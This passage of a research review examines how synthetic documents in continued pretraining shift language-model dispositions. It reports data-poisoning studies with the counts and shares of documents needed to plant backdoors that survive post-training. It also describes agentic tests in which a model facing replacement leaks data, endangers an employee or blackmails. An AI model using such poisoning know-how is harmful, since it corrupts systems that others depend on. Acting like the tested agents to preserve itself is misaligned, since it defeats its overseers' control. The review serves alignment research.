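A separate experiment with a control arm gives a better idea of the content's effect. The researchers trained one model on documents about animal welfare and another on similarly produced documents about urban density. The first scored 56% on ANIMA and the second 45%. This 11-point difference is much smaller than 36 points, but the form of the text can't explain it. The animal documents also raised scores on a short test of compassion towards people, whom the documents never mentioned.

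Which model writes the documents seems to matter about as much as doubling the dose. With identical instructions, documents by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 47%, compared with 38% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37% for Grok-4-Fast, based on one training run each. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also graded the answers, so part of its lead could come from giving higher scores to text that resembles its own. Grading the same answers with a different model would be a simple test of this.

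## What post-training leaves of the shift

The animal welfare documents lost their advantage after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction tuning. The effect of Tice and colleagues' positive documents lasted better. Their continued pretraining moved the base model by 44 points, and a 20-point gap remained after post-training. Most people only use the finished model, so the number of tokens it takes to shift a base model may not be the relevant measure.

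### How fine-tuning can enlarge or erase a shift

Fine-tuning can erase a shift by teaching the model directly what to do. In Baines and colleagues' shipping experiments, one version of the task tuning contained only examples that followed the charter. Afterwards every model, including those that had trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers, followed the charter in at least 92% of decisions.

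Fine-tuning can also enlarge a shift. After 190 million tokens of charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters and the largest in these experiments, chose the charter's crew 33% of the time before task tuning, compared with 16% for the replay-only version. Task tuning on examples that fitted both motives raised these rates to 90% and 37%. The gap grew from 17 points to 53, so testing only before task tuning would have missed most of the effect. The examples taught both versions to assign crews, and the documents influenced which rule they learned to use.

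Bayes' rule gives a rough account of both cases. Let $C$ be the hypothesis that the assistant in the examples follows the charter, and $M$ the hypothesis that it maximises profit. After examples $x_1$ to $x_n$, the odds are

$$\frac{P(C \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(M \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(M)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid C)}{P(x_i \mid M)}.$$

The documents set the first ratio on the right, and each example multiplies it. An example that fits both hypotheses equally well multiplies it by 1, so even thousands of them leave the odds unchanged. An example that is ten times as likely under $M$ divides the odds by ten, and a few of those would outweigh almost any set of documents. Neural networks don't carry out this calculation, but we can compare its predictions with the results.

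### Dose and model size in the shipping experiments

The same experiments provide the main evidence on dose and model size together, covering models from 4 billion to about 110 billion parameters and doses from 1 million to 1 billion tokens. The charter ranks crews by rules such as who has had the fewest runs this year, and none of the rules involve cost. In the test cases, the crew selected under the charter cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest crew on average.

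The table shows how often each model chose the charter's crew after task tuning. In the last two columns, 2% of the task-tuning examples favoured profit. The token counts include four passes over the same documents, so 50 million tokens means 12.5 million distinct ones.

| Model | Document tokens | Charter documents | Replay only | Charter documents, 2% conflict | Replay only, 2% conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
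| Gemma 3 4B | 1 million | 11% | 12% | 11% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5 million | 11% | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50 million | 12% | 9% | 12% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 million | 18% | 21% | 7% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5 million | 39% | 29% | 7% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 19 million | 49% | 18% | 9% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | 65% | 22% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 million | 48% | 40% | 5% | 4% |
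| Gemma 3 27B | 19 million | 46% | 32% | 6% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 million | 62% | 26% | 8% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 190 million | 75% | 43% | 5% | 10% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 20 million | 84% | 53% | 15% | 4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 90% | 37% | 13% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 billion | 89% | not run | 17% | not run |

(In the 2% columns, the 4B figures rest on an earlier draw of conflict cases, so they aren't directly comparable with those of the larger models. The 20-million-token row uses an earlier training recipe.)

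The smallest model, at 4B parameters, did not respond at any dose, although at 50 million tokens it had three times as many tokens per parameter as the 12B model, which responded strongly. Tokens per parameter is therefore a poor way to state this budget. One result hints that the documents did affect the 4B model. When 2% of the task-tuning examples favoured the charter, the version trained on 50 million tokens of charter documents chose the charter's crew 26% of the time, compared with 11% for the replay-only version.

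In the larger models, the effect generally grew with the number of tokens. The 12B model gained about 8 points per doubling between 5 million and 50 million tokens, and the 27B model gained about 5 per doubling between 5 million and 190 million. GLM-4.5-Air gained nothing from 190 million to 1 billion, perhaps because it was already near the top of the scale. These figures come from single runs, so the shape of each curve is uncertain.

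The kind of document mattered about as much as the dose. Half of the usual documents work through a specific assignment, and the rest discuss the charter in general terms. Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples with general discussion at the same token count. At 50 million tokens, the 12B model then chose the charter's crew 37% of the time, compared with 65% with the usual mix and 22% with replay only. The usual mix reached roughly 37% with 5 million tokens. A good part of its effect may therefore come from the worked examples, which are demonstrations written as prose.

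### Reversal by 164 examples

The shift was fragile, as the last two columns of the table show. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 task-tuning examples with cases in which the assistant picks the cheapest crew instead of the charter's. GLM-4.5-Air, which had been trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents, went from following the charter 90% of the time to 13%.

This small set of examples has three reported sizes: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. Each example is 300 to 1,200 tokens long, so all 164 contain between 49,000 and 197,000. If they average around 500 tokens, one pass is just over 80,000 tokens and the two passes used in training are somewhere near 180,000, so both of the larger figures could be right. The 45,000 figure is too low for the stated lengths. All three overstate how many tokens the model learned from, because only the assistant's answers, about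 2% of each example, counted towards the loss. That leaves roughly 3,500 tokens over both passes.

The same 164 examples also had a large effect on models that had no charter documents to overcome, taking the replay-only GLM-4.5-Air from 37% to 5%. When the 164 examples favoured the charter instead, the 12B replay-only model rose from 22% to 65%, the same rate that 50 million tokens of charter documents had produced. Only these examples distinguish the two rules, and they all favour the same one, so Bayes' rule would also predict a reversal. The reversal therefore doesn't show that one token of fine-tuning outweighs thousands of tokens of documents.

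A low learning rate during midtraining doesn't explain the fragility either. The peak was only $10^{-5}$, but the learning rates summed over every step of the billion-token run come to about 0.04, more than the 0.027 for the continued run of Tice and colleagues. The model still followed the charter only 17% of the time after the billion-token run.

Some of the shift did survive in the largest model. In log-odds, the gap between the charter-trained and replay-only versions of GLM-4.5-Air, at 190 million tokens, was 2.7 without conflicting examples and 1.0 with them. The profit-trained version held up better still. After 164 examples favouring the charter, it chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, compared with 9% for the replay-only version. (Baines and colleagues describe this model as following the charter, but it chose the charter's crew only 38% of the time.)

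The result from another mix is harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule. When 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest fitted both, most of the documents' effect disappeared. Equal evidence on each side should have cancelled out and left that effect in place. Perhaps the model learned from this mix that either choice was acceptable.

When Baines and colleagues told the 27B model at test time to follow the charter, without listing its rules, its choices barely changed and the lost preference did not return. Listing the rules did help.

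Other suppressed behaviour does return with the right prompt. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models learned a made-up word in midtraining and were then fine-tuned on risky advice. They behaved fairly well under an ordinary prompt, but when the prompt included the word, their misalignment rose to about the level of models that had not been inoculated. The result suggests that fine-tuning, not the topic of the midtraining documents, tied the behaviour to the word. A test with one prompt can miss a disposition that fine-tuning has made conditional on the prompt.

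### Rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrates

Developers can't demonstrate every situation, and documents appeal to them partly because they might cover what the examples leave out. Baines and colleagues tested this by task-tuning models on examples that followed five of the charter's seven clauses. On cases that depended on the other two, 190 million tokens of charter documents raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in the 27B model. Removing worked examples of those two clauses from the documents reduced both gains.

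A second setting used documents about "Python 4", a fictional version of the programming language. Fine-tuning demonstrated four of Python 4's rules and omitted four others. The table shows how often models used the omitted rules when a problem called for them.

| Model | Document tokens | Before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 22 million | 47.7% | 25.2% | 9.2% |
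| Gemma 4 12B | 40 million | 39.1% | 41.2% | 8.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 40 million | 49.2% | 45.5% | 26.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56 million | 59.6% | 59.2% | 24.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 40 million | 40.6% | 27.7% | 10.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 200 million | 74.6% | 67.8% | 49.6% |

Fine-tuning on 1,024 examples sharply reduced use of the omitted rules, even though none of the examples demonstrated them. In GLM-4.5-Air, more continued pretraining gave some protection. The model trained on 40 million tokens lost about three quarters of its use of these rules, while the one trained on 200 million lost a third. These rules are coding habits rather than values, but the results show that the token budget for continued pretraining may have to grow with the amount of fine-tuning that follows.

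### Documents about a model's own specification

The most encouraging results come from training on documents about a Model Spec, a developer's written description of how its model should behave and why. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents of this kind, then fine-tuned the models on conversations that follow the spec.

Their simplest experiment used preferences about cheese. One set of documents explained that a preference for cream cheese over Brie came from cream cheese's affordability, and another set explained that it came from cream cheese's association with America. One copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model trained on each set, and both copies then trained on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability documents came to prefer affordable things in fields such as art and transport, and the other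 endorsed more pro-American opinions.

In a harder test, on agentic misalignment, the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and could try to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The documents for this test totaled 41 million tokens. The starting models seem to have been post-trained already, since Baines and colleagues identify one as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

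| Model | Before | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Documents and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the result of combining them. The documents also cut the fine-tuning data needed for a given result by a factor of about 40 for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, the factor was about 60 when the examples left out the assistant's reasoning and about 10 when they included it.

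This scaling test varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples but kept the documents at 41 million tokens, so it measures how much fine-tuning those documents can replace, not whether 4 million tokens would have been enough. With the largest amount of fine-tuning on written reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them, and misalignment was close to zero in both cases. Each point in the scaling test comes from one training run, whereas the main results average four.

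Baines and colleagues reproduced much of this work. Their measurements of the released models came close to the published rates, at 3% and 11% for the combined treatment. For the cheese experiment, they used a stricter measure of whether documents and fine-tuning reinforce each other. If $T$ is how strongly a model shows a trait, the extra effect of having both is

$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{fine-tuning only}} - T_{\text{documents only}} + T_{\text{neither}}.$$

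Across six models and two traits, this was clearly positive in six of twelve cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. The cheese result is therefore less dependable than the original suggests. The same formula gives 36 points for GLM-4.5-Air's choices in the shipping task, with task tuning as the fine-tuning.

They also added conflicting examples to the agentic experiment. When they reversed 2% of the fine-tuning responses, Qwen2.5's misalignment rate rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, but reached 65% without them. The documents still gave a 34-point benefit, although the same share of conflicting data had almost eliminated the charter's effect. This may be because the other 98% of the examples demonstrated good conduct, whereas in the shipping task they favoured neither rule. At 20% conflicting data, however, the document-trained model was as misaligned as the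 original.

### A larger dose with no broad effect

OpenAI used about eight times as many document tokens as Li and colleagues and found no consistent effect in realistic tests. It trained two copies of a pretrained model, about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini, on 340 million tokens of documents from Tice and colleagues, without replay. One copy was trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems and the other on documents about badly behaved ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then received supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar problems to train their reasoning, but no safety training.

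On the multiple-choice questions that Tice and colleagues wrote, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the original study. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions. In five of seven chat tests, the model trained on documents about good behaviour scored about the same as the one trained on documents about bad behaviour. The model trained on bad behaviour did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Results varied across individual agentic tests, such as those for falsifying logs or cheating on impossible coding tasks, and the average showed no significant difference.

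Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report a more positive result from Anthropic. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about an AI that follows Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, then on general chat examples. The stories didn't involve blackmail or the other test situations, yet they significantly lowered misalignment in agentic tests. Training on such stories together with a large set of documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They also report that the gains persisted through reinforcement learning.

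### Why the studies disagree

Four experiments with similar aims reached quite different results.

| Study | Document tokens | Training afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baines and colleagues | 1 million to 1 billion | Task examples that fit both motives | Large shift, mostly reversed by 2% conflicting examples |
| Li and colleagues | 41 million | Conversations that follow the spec | Misalignment down to 5% and 7% |
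| OpenAI | 340 million | Reasoning training, no safety data | Clear shift only near the training text |
| Kutasov and colleagues | 14 million in the first test | General chat examples | Significantly less agentic misalignment |

OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few. That is possible, since the model's size is undisclosed, but the successful experiments used far fewer tokens, so this is not the most likely explanation.

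The documents are a better candidate explanation. OpenAI's described AI systems facing particular dilemmas, while Li and colleagues' explained the principles behind a model's conduct. Li and colleagues also compared different specs at a fixed token count. With five bare rules, Qwen2.5 twisted its own policies to justify harm in 20% of cases. Adding explanations to the rules cut this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules cut it only to 12%. But Anthropic's stories were also fiction about AI systems, so the type of document can't be the whole explanation.

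Content matters just as much in fine-tuning data. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 30 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant resists temptations much like those in the tests. Misalignment fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also showed good ethical reasoning, the rate was about 3%, and scaling to 85 million tokens brought it to about 1%. Training on 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas worked as well, though this data resembled the tests much less.

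The most important difference is probably the training that came after the documents. Li and colleagues next trained on examples of the intended behaviour, and found that documents alone did much less. OpenAI's reasoning training contained no such examples, so there was little reason to expect it to bring out what the documents taught. A related experiment by Baines and colleagues supports this. They added the weight changes from 190 million tokens of charter documents to an instruction-tuned Gemma 4 model, then trained it by reinforcement learning on cases that fitted both motives. Without written reasoning, the model followed the charter only 8 percentage points more often than the control. With reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

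Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect, since Anthropic's gains survived it. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when safety training doesn't cover a situation. Their evidence includes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, reports that a scaled-down version of the company's alignment training on a smaller model reduced agentic misalignment only slightly, and that the improvement levelled off early. If post-training leaves some situations uncovered, documents can still influence behaviour in them. But OpenAI's training also left safety situations uncovered, so this idea doesn't explain OpenAI's result.

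The tests account for some of the disagreement. OpenAI's chat tests included a version of a blackmail scenario from 2025 research, which the other two studies also used for their agentic tests. It was the only chat test in which the model trained on good behaviour clearly did better than the model trained on bad behaviour, so the three studies' results agree in direction on the scenario they share. That scenario also leaves a lot of room for improvement, with starting rates above 50% in the other two studies. To separate these explanations, researchers could train versions of one base model on every combination of the two kinds of document and the two kinds of post-training, then give them all the same tests.

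### Do models revert to their pretraining?

Ji and colleagues argue that alignment is fragile because pretraining is so much larger. In their account of training as compression, later training that disturbs a model changes how well it compresses each earlier dataset, by an amount inversely proportional to that dataset's size. Write $\gamma_0$ for the normalised compression rate of the original text, with $N_0$ tokens, and $\gamma_1$ for that of the alignment text, with $N_1$ tokens. In symbols, the claim is roughly

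$$\frac{|\Delta\gamma_1|}{|\Delta\gamma_0|} \approx \frac{N_0}{N_1}.$$

If a model is pretrained on 15 trillion tokens and then trained on 500 million tokens of documents, the pretraining data is 30,000 times larger. A later change to the model that barely affects its fit to general text could therefore ruin its fit to the documents. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity, and predict that further training tends to pull a model back towards its pretraining distribution.

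The reversal from 90% to 13% is weaker evidence for elasticity than it looks, because the details don't fit. GLM-4.5-Air without charter documents followed the charter 37% of the time, so a model returning to its earlier tendencies should have stopped near there, but this one went well past that point in the direction of the new examples. The same examples also took the replay-only version from 37% to 5%, though it had no alignment training to lose. Another 8,192 examples, which fitted both motives, strengthened the preference for the charter even though they also disturbed the model's parameters.

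Elasticity also implies that a shift produced by a larger set of documents should be more durable. The Python 4 results in GLM-4.5-Air support this, since five times as many tokens cut the proportional loss by about half. But in the shipping task, a similar increase, from 190 million to 1 billion tokens, hardly helped against conflicting examples. Anthropic's models also did not drift back during reinforcement learning, and their alignment continued to improve.

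The theorem concerns compression rather than choices, so these comparisons don't refute it. A model could lose much of its fit to the documents' wording and still make the decisions they recommend. But the content of the later training predicts these results better than the ratio of dataset sizes does. To estimate how many tokens a lasting shift takes, a developer would need to know what the fine-tuning will demonstrate and how often it will contradict the documents.

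## Number of documents or share of the corpus

Under elasticity, how durable a shift is depends on the size of the target text relative to everything else the model has read. But research on data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful documents in a training corpus, has found that for some behaviours a few hundred documents are enough, however much other text surrounds them. If dispositions worked this way, a token budget measured in a small run would also be enough in a much larger one.

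### Two predictions for a larger corpus

Let $n$ be the number of target documents and $N$ the number of other documents. According to the count hypothesis, the effect depends only on $n$. According to the share hypothesis, it depends on $n/(n+N)$. For small shares, we can write the number of documents needed for a given effect as

$$n^* = k\,N^{\gamma},$$

where $k$ is a constant. The count hypothesis says that $\gamma$ is 0 and the share hypothesis says that it is 1. The truth could lie in between.

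Suppose 1,000 documents about honest AI systems, mixed with a million ordinary ones, halve a model's rate of deceptive answers. The developer then uses ten times as much ordinary text. If the effect depends on the number of documents, 1,000 will still halve the rate. If it depends on their share of the corpus, halving the rate will take 10,000, and 1,000 will do only as much as 100 did before. In the charter experiments, the 12-billion-parameter model gained about 8 points per doubling of the dose, and at that rate a tenfold dilution would reduce the gain by about 27 points.

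In a continued pretraining run, ordinary text can come before the target documents (the original pretraining), among them (replay) or after them (any later training).

### 250 documents in corpora of different sizes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models from scratch to have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In this case, the behaviour was writing gibberish. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and, in the main comparison, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 target documents, or about 420,000 tokens, but at none with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

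This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ordinary text, because the models trained on more of it were also larger, and larger models may learn from fewer examples. But the researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. The table shows the results for the 600-million-parameter model, with shares calculated from the average document length.

| Training tokens | 100 documents | 250 documents |
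|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 0.0028%, failed | 0.0070%, worked |
| 12 billion | 0.0014%, failed | 0.0035%, worked |
| 24 billion | 0.0007%, failed | 0.0018%, worked |

The share hypothesis can't explain why the backdoor failed at 0.0028% of one corpus but worked at 0.0018% of another. However, the corpora differ in size only by a factor of four, so the pattern of success and failure alone would fit any $\gamma$ up to about 0.66. The effect was also similarly strong across the corpora, which favours a value closer to zero.

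Souly and colleagues tested mixing more directly by resuming the training of Pythia 6.9B with a trigger that made the model switch from English to German. Target examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the text. The backdoor's success depended mainly on how many target examples the model had seen, but the model needed more of them when many shared a batch. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive update steps on target text. If so, exposure should be measured partly in steps rather than documents. Tice and colleagues' continued run trained on roughly 340,000 documents in only 238 steps, so it may have used far more documents than it needed.

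The amount of ordinary text a model had already trained on made no visible difference to how much target text it needed to learn the backdoor. Three Pythia checkpoints, trained on about 73 billion to 298 billion tokens, all learned it after about four batches of target text at the same learning rate. This is the closest test of whether the target text's share of all training matters, and it suggests that it doesn't, at least over a fourfold range.

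Further training on ordinary text slowly reduced the backdoor's success rate over at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The speed of the decline depended on how the researchers had mixed the target text. They tested only three mixtures, so they draw no conclusion about which kind makes the backdoor last longest.

The timing of ordinary text also mattered in fine-tuning. When target examples were spread through the data, increasing the dataset for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the backdoor. A formula fitted to these runs implies that a dataset ten times larger needs only about 6% more target examples to reach an 80% success rate. But when the target examples came first, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards removed the backdoor almost entirely.

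The number of examples needed also varies with the learning rate and the behaviour. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate to a sixteenth. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B with a backdoor that affects how an AI agent uses tools. No run succeeded in installing the backdoor with fewer than 750 target examples, even when these made up almost half of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000.

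### Experiments that set the dose as a share

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, set the amount of poisoned data as a share of the corpus. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then post-trained them. The main dose was 0.1% of the corpus, or 100 million tokens.

| Behaviour | Needs a trigger | Persists after post-training at 0.1% |
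|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | yes | yes |
| Repeating the prompt | yes | yes |
| Complying with harmful requests | yes | no |
| Favouring a product or a false claim | no | yes |

The experiment tested smaller shares only for gibberish, which persisted at 0.001% of the corpus, or a million tokens. The last row is the closest to a disposition, because the model favoured one printer brand, for example, regardless of who asked. The experiment doesn't show whether a tenth as much data would have been enough.

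Every model trained on the same amount of text, so a larger share always meant more target text, and the experiment alone can't separate the two hypotheses. Comparing it with the work of Souly and colleagues helps a little. Their 600-million-parameter model didn't learn to write gibberish from 100 documents at a share of 0.0028%, whereas Zhang and colleagues succeeded with a model of the same size at 0.001%. The successful run had the smaller share but about six times as many target tokens, which fits the count hypothesis. The comparison is rough because the documents and tests were different.

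A count that is enough for gibberish may be far too small for something more complex. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports on a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, with one seed. When 0.1% of the tokens were target text, the trigger worked after post-training in at least one of 32 attempts on 20% of prompts. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. The smallest share was about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough for gibberish.

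### Why a rare trigger may follow a count

The trigger in these experiments appears almost nowhere else in the corpus, so no other text teaches the model a different response to it. A simple formula shows why this could matter. Suppose a fraction $\rho$ of ordinary documents show a different response in the situation that the target documents describe. If the model learns the average of what it has read about that situation, it will show the target behaviour at a rate of

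$$p = \frac{n}{n + \rho N}.$$

The size of the corpus doesn't matter for a rare trigger, because $\rho$ is zero, but it does for a general disposition, where $\rho$ is above zero. If 1,000 documents about honest AI systems are added to a million ordinary documents, of which 0.01%, or 100, show AI systems lying, the formula gives a rate of honest behaviour of 91%. With ten times as much ordinary text, the rate falls to 50%, and with a hundred times as much, to 9%.

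This formula rests on an argument rather than a finding, and it ignores learning rates and the order of the text. It is the proportional formula from the start of the report, but it counts only relevant text. It implies that a disposition could depend on the number of relevant documents rather than their share of the corpus if the extra text were all recipes and football reports, because these contain no information about whether AI systems lie.

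There is some evidence that a few examples contradicting a behavior weaken it more than many examples that don't involve it. Souly and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor using 90 or 180 target examples in a dataset of 10,000. The thousands of clean examples didn't prevent the backdoor, but fine-tuning afterwards on 100 examples of answering German questions in English cut its success rate to below 30%. Part of the difference is due to timing, since the contradicting examples came last.

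Ordinary text can even strengthen a triggered behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for a bird species and the assistant gives a name that went out of use after the 19th century. When "Michael" then asked general questions, 8.1% of the model's replies sounded as if they came from the 19th century. When they added 20,000 examples in which other users asked the same thing and received current names, the figure rose to 71.9%. Replies to other users rarely changed.

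Their explanation uses a simple regression. Let $a$ be the part of the trait that the model attributes to the task and $b$ the part that it attributes to the trigger. The target examples always contain both, so they establish only that

$$a + b = 1.$$

The clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait, so $a = 0$ and therefore $b = 1$. A pretraining corpus always provides this contrast because it is full of text without the trigger. That may be why extra ordinary text did so little to weaken the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

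Clean text can't make up for having too few target examples, though. In the same experiment with Gemma 3 4B, 600 target examples produced the old-fashioned persona in 77.3% of replies to Michael, but 100 examples in a dataset of the same size produced it in only 7.7%. The benefit of clean text also depends on the trigger. In a related experiment on a tendency to answer in German, the benefit vanished when Clarke and colleagues removed the trigger from the target examples. A developer who wants a model to be honest with everyone has no trigger to use, so there is no reason to expect clean text to help.

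### Tests without a trigger

Tice and colleagues provide the best available test of this argument. Their positive documents made up either 1% of midtraining or half of a continued run. Models trained on unfiltered web text made fewer misaligned choices when the documents were concentrated, but concentration made no real difference for models trained on filtered text, which contained few other descriptions of AI. This fits the argument, since share should matter only when there is competing text. But these are single runs with misalignment rates close to zero, and the midtraining documents were also followed by more ordinary text than those in the continued run.

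Kumar and colleagues tested smaller doses of documents about AI users who exploit others. They trained Qwen3-32B, an instruction-tuned model, with LoRA, so their doses may not carry over to a base model. Every run used about 42.6 million tokens, and only the proportion of target documents to web text changed. The table gives the range over three seeds for the first of their two corpora.

| Share of tokens | Distinct documents | Estimated presentations |
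|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14–15 | 42–45 |
| 1% | 130–131 | 392–395 |
| 10% | 1,286–1,305 | 3,880–3,937 |
| 100% | 12,358 | 38,871 |

The mixed runs trained the model on each document about three times, and each time counts as one presentation. When the documents made up 1% of the corpus, the model already endorsed their claims far more often than after training on web text alone. This took about 426,000 target tokens, almost the same number as in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. So a belief that needs no trigger can shift after a similarly small amount of text. But 1% is about 6,000 times the share that those 250 documents had in the largest model's corpus, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen at a share that small.

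As the share rose, the models' actions didn't change in the same way as their stated beliefs. In the trust game, models trained on either corpus sent a stranger less at a share of 100% than at 1%, but a higher share didn't consistently reduce trust. In another version of the game, the model trained entirely on exploitative users sent a stranger $3.47, compared with $1.54 for the original model.

Kumar and colleagues also measured beliefs at several points in each run and plotted them against the estimated number of presentations. If only that number mattered, the curves for different shares would coincide. They caution that the plot can't establish a common threshold, because the runs also differ in their number of distinct documents and in their background text. Differences in learning rate also complicate the comparison. The 10% run reached 390 presentations at step 130, when its learning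 rate was still below half its peak. The 1% run reached that number only at the end of training, after 1,299 steps.

A better test would keep the same 1,000 documents about honest AI systems and increase the other text tenfold in two ways. One version would add only text that doesn't mention AI, and the other would add ordinary web text, including stories about dangerous machines. If the argument is right, only the second version should weaken the effect. No one seems to have published this experiment for a disposition.

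### Thresholds in share and model size

For some kinds of knowledge, the share of the corpus clearly matters, not just the number of documents. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with invented biographies, then asked for details such as a person's birthplace or employer. With 320,000 biographies, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and its accuracy rose steadily only above 30%. With 1.28 million biographies, a 410-million-parameter model had near-zero accuracy when they made up 30% of the text, but about 80% accuracy when they made up 40%.

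Longer training barely helped at a share of 20%. Accuracy stayed near zero even though the smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times. At a share of 40%, the larger model reached 80% accuracy after only about 100 exposures to each biography.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A small model can't store everything, so training favours whatever lowers the average loss most for the space it takes up, and a rare biography loses out to common patterns in web text. In their theory, the lowest frequency at which a model with $M$ parameters learns a fact is

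$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}},$$

where $\alpha$ describes how quickly larger models get better at predicting web text. The measured exponent was 1.15, close to the predicted 1.28. At 1.15, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare.

Facts also competed for exposure in continued pretraining. When real biographies made up 10% of the text for a Pythia model, randomly discarding half of them quadrupled the number of facts it learned, because each remaining biography appeared twice as often. A model can therefore learn more from a fixed training budget when the text contains fewer distinct facts.

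These results conflict less with the poisoning experiments than the 30% threshold suggests. At that threshold, the biographical text was divided among 320,000 people, so each biography made up about one millionth of the corpus. The 250 poisoned documents together made up a similar share, 1.6 millionths, of the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used.

The theory also predicts a nearly constant count when the corpus grows in proportion to the model, as it did in their main comparison. The number of documents needed is the threshold frequency multiplied by the size of the corpus, so it would change as

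$$M^{-1.15} \times M = M^{-0.15}.$$

Going from 600 million to 13 billion parameters would therefore lower it by a little over a third. An experiment that tested only 100, 250 and 500 documents could easily miss a decrease of that size. The stronger evidence that the count matters, rather than the share, comes from varying the corpus size fourfold at a fixed model size, since this theory would predict that a larger corpus needs more documents. However, applying a law for facts in small models to backdoors in larger ones is speculative.

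Capacity is probably less of a constraint on dispositions than on facts. A single tendency to be honest takes up much less space than hundreds of thousands of unrelated birthplaces, and it helps to predict many documents. Even so, a model may be too small to learn a complicated value at any practical dose. This could be why the 4-billion-parameter model didn't respond to the charter documents.
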